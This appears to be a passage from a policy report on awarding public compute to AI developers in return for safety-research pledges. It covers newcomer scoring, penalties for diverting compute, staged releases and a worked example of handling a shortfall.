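*Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) tested newcomer scores with 243 participants in a Rome laboratory. Two sellers competed in three auctions, and a third could join for the last one. The winner of each auction chose whether to supply high quality, which cost more. In some versions, a seller that had supplied high quality received double its bid if it also won the next auction, so it could afford to bid lower. The newcomer received no bonus, a medium one, or the same bonus as a seller with a good record.

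With no bonus, newcomers joined less often than when past quality didn't count, though the difference was not statistically significant. With the middle or full bonus, they joined 8 to 10 percentage points more often. The share of winners supplying high quality in the first auction rose from 18% to about 80%, whichever bonus the newcomer got. The middle bonus was best for the buyer, who paid about 4% more than without the scheme, versus almost 13% more with the full bonus.

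This is some support for giving C the average of 0.7. But newcomers could win only the last auction, after which no seller had a financial reason to supply quality. The experiment therefore shows that a generous score attracts newcomers, but not that they keep their promises.

A rate of 0.7 would also let A raise its score from 7.5 to 10.5 by bidding through a new company. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) found that on the internet, where people can easily change names, a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built a reputation. That would favor a rate of 0.5, but the argument is weaker for leading AI developers because they would find it hard to hide who they are. Under FAR, agencies should also consider the records of predecessor companies and key staff. This would link A's new company to A's record, and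 it might give C a partial record if its founders had run safety teams elsewhere.

The body could use the cautious rate and give C another way to prove itself, such as 2.5 million GPU-hours set aside for newcomers, separate from the main award. If C's starting rate of 0.5 is given the weight of four pledges, delivering one pledge in full would raise it to 0.6, and a second would raise it to 0.67. If B and C repeated their bids, C would tie with B after the first success and beat it after the second.

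Public research programs already release some awards in stages. ACCESS, an American program that gives researchers time on publicly funded computers, examines larger requests more closely. ACCESS's *Use credits* lists limits of 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits for its three smaller types of award. Researchers receive half of the credits at first and the rest after they submit a progress report of up to three pages. A report that short may be enough for a university project, but an outside assessor should check C's work.

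A small award is an imperfect test. It provides 2.5 million GPU-hours, or about 285 chips running for a year, so C would give up relatively little by keeping its 25% pledge and could do so just to win a much larger award later. C may also have no use for so few chips if it wants to train a leading model. Still, the body would learn something about C while risking only a twentieth as much compute.

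### Setting the penalty for B

Suppose the body decides on the 0.5 rate and the small award for C, so B wins the 50 million GPU-hours. B must use 10% of them, or 5 million, for safety research. At an assumed $2 each, those hours are worth $10 million. The $2 price is slightly low, since SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists contract prices of $2.10 to $2.70 for Nvidia's H100 chip in April 2026.

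An assessor will check B's job log for ten random days in each quarter. If B diverts its safety chips to product work on a fifth of days, the sampling formula gives the assessor a 0.89 chance of noticing. The body guesses that the chance of actually making B pay is 0.5. By the deterrence inequality, the penalty must exceed

$$\frac{\$10\text{ million}}{0.89 \times 0.5} \approx \$22.5\text{ million}$$

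At $2.70 an hour, the penalty would have to exceed about $30 million. The $22.5 million figure is slightly cautious for a total breach, because a developer that diverted every chip every day would almost certainly be caught. Spread over the 5 million GPU-hours, $22.5 million comes to $4.50 for each GPU-hour B fails to deliver.

The body also releases the compute in four quarterly stages of 12.5 million GPU-hours. If B pays 50 cents an hour less than it would elsewhere, each stage is worth $6.25 million to it. B could save $2.5 million by skipping its safety research for one stage, but it would have a 44.5% chance of losing the next stage. That is an expected loss of about $2.8 million, barely enough to outweigh the saving. If the discount were 40 cents, the expected loss would be about $2.2 million, and B would gain by skipping the research.

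The last stage needs a bond of more than $5.6 million because B has no later stage to lose. This reasoning fits the Rome experiment, in which the share of sellers supplying high quality fell sharply in the last auction.

### A shortfall in the second stage

B delivers its full 1.25 million chip-hours of safety research in the first stage but reports 1 million in the second. The assessor picks 100 of that 1 million at random, finds that 30 went to product work, and then checks all the larger jobs. The final count is 700,000 chip-hours of safety research, 550,000 fewer than the agreement seems to require.

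**Notice.** The assessor sends B this figure with the relevant log entries, and B gets two weeks to reply. The US Energy Department's Advanced Scientific Computing Research program (ASCR) follows a similar procedure when it takes back compute that researchers are using too slowly. According to its *Allocation Reduction Information*, ASCR will remind researchers two weeks before each cut and let them ask for an exemption up to a week before it. The cuts follow a published scale, under which a project that has used less than a quarter of its hours by March 1, 2027 will lose half of what remains. ASCR makes these cuts for slow use, not broken promises, so it is a precedent only for the procedure.

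B gives two reasons for its shortfall. First, a cooling failure at the awarding body's data center cut the second stage from 12.5 million GPU-hours to 10 million. B promised a percentage, so it owed only 1 million hours, and the body accepts this. Second, B argues that the rejected jobs were safety research because they taught a model to follow instructions better. The assessor disagrees because the agreement excludes doubtful cases. The shortfall is now 300,000 hours, or 30% of what B owed.

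**Cure period.** B gets 60 days to make up the missing hours on other chips it owns or rents. The body starts the third stage on time but holds back 30% of it. B makes up 200,000 hours, which leaves 10% of its second-stage promise undelivered.

The body releases most of what it held back but keeps 10% of the third stage, or 1.25 million GPU-hours. This costs B $625,000 in lost discount, about three times the $200,000 it saved by not delivering the 100,000 hours. If B still hasn't delivered those hours when the third stage ends, the body can add the withheld GPU-hours to C's small award. With another user waiting, the body loses little by withholding the chips, and officials have less reason to back down.

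The European Union uses a similar sequence in its Recovery and Resilience Facility, which pays member governments after they complete agreed reforms and investments. In one case, the European Commission explained why it considered two milestones unmet and gave Bulgaria a month to respond. If the Commission was still unsatisfied, it would withhold part of the payment by a standard method, and Bulgaria would have six months to fix the problem. Withholding only part of the money avoids an all-or-nothing choice. The Brussels Times' *EU holds back funds over Bulgaria’s unfulfilled milestones amid reform demands* (2026) reports that the Commission approved another Bulgarian request in 2026, for €1.1 billion, although the country had completed only 23 of 26 milestones and targets, but warned that it might withhold some of the money.

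The Commission has carried out this threat. Romania Insider's *EC withholds EUR 459 mln under Romania's third Resilience Facility disbursement request* reports that Romania eventually received €351 million of its suspended money and lost €459 million. The Commission paid Romania in part for unfinished work, including €166 million of a €231 million grant tied to pension reform.

A fixed formula makes it harder for officials to give in, but it may be too rigid for unusual cases. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs supercomputers for the Energy Department, leaves more room for judgment. Its *Pullback Policy* only caps how much ALCF will take back from a slow project, and ALCF decides each case with the project's leaders. For B, the body should probably use the formula and publish its reasons for any exception, because a large company has more to gain from lobbying than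 a university team.

The assessor counts late hours at half their value, so B's recorded score for the second stage is 80%. If B keeps its promise in the remaining stages, it will score about 96% for the whole award, which is better than its earlier 90%. One bad quarter therefore has little effect on B's record, and most of the deterrence has to come from the withheld compute.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

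Some bunching of promises at the cap is normal, but the body should worry when developers that have never spent more than 5% on safety also promise 15%. B has a strong reason to promise 15% too. If it had done so instead of promising 10%, it would have scored 13.5 and beaten C even at the 0.7 rate. It might still have delivered only 9%, and its record would not have shown the shortfall until the next award. If delivery rates fall as promises rise, the body should lower the cap or ask bidders to show that they can staff the research they promise.

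Frequent disputes about definitions are another warning sign. The argument over B's instruction-following jobs was easy to settle because the agreement covered doubtful cases. If most notices lead to arguments about what counts as safety research, developers have probably found a gap in the wording. The body should close the gap before the next award, since changing the definition during the current one would let the developer blame the body for any shortfall.

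It is also suspicious if the body never withholds a stage. If developers fell short in a fifth of stages, the chance of 20 stages in a row without a shortfall would be only about 1%. The winners may be unusually reliable, but the assessor may also be missing breaches, or officials may be excusing them. If the assessor has reported six shortfalls and the body has withheld nothing, officials are excusing them. If the assessor has reported none, the body should have someone else repeat some of the checks.

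A developer that learns in its first month that a planned experiment won't work has a good reason to ask to revise its pledge. But if most requests arrive in the last two weeks of a quarter, developers are probably trying to avoid a shortfall they can already see coming. A cutoff date for requests would help. In the European fund's final year, the European Commission expected governments to propose changes to their plans by May 31, 2026, three months before the August 31 deadline for adopting them, and would not guarantee to assess later requests in time. Some developers would rush to file requests just before the cutoff, but they would know less at that point about whether they were going to miss the target.
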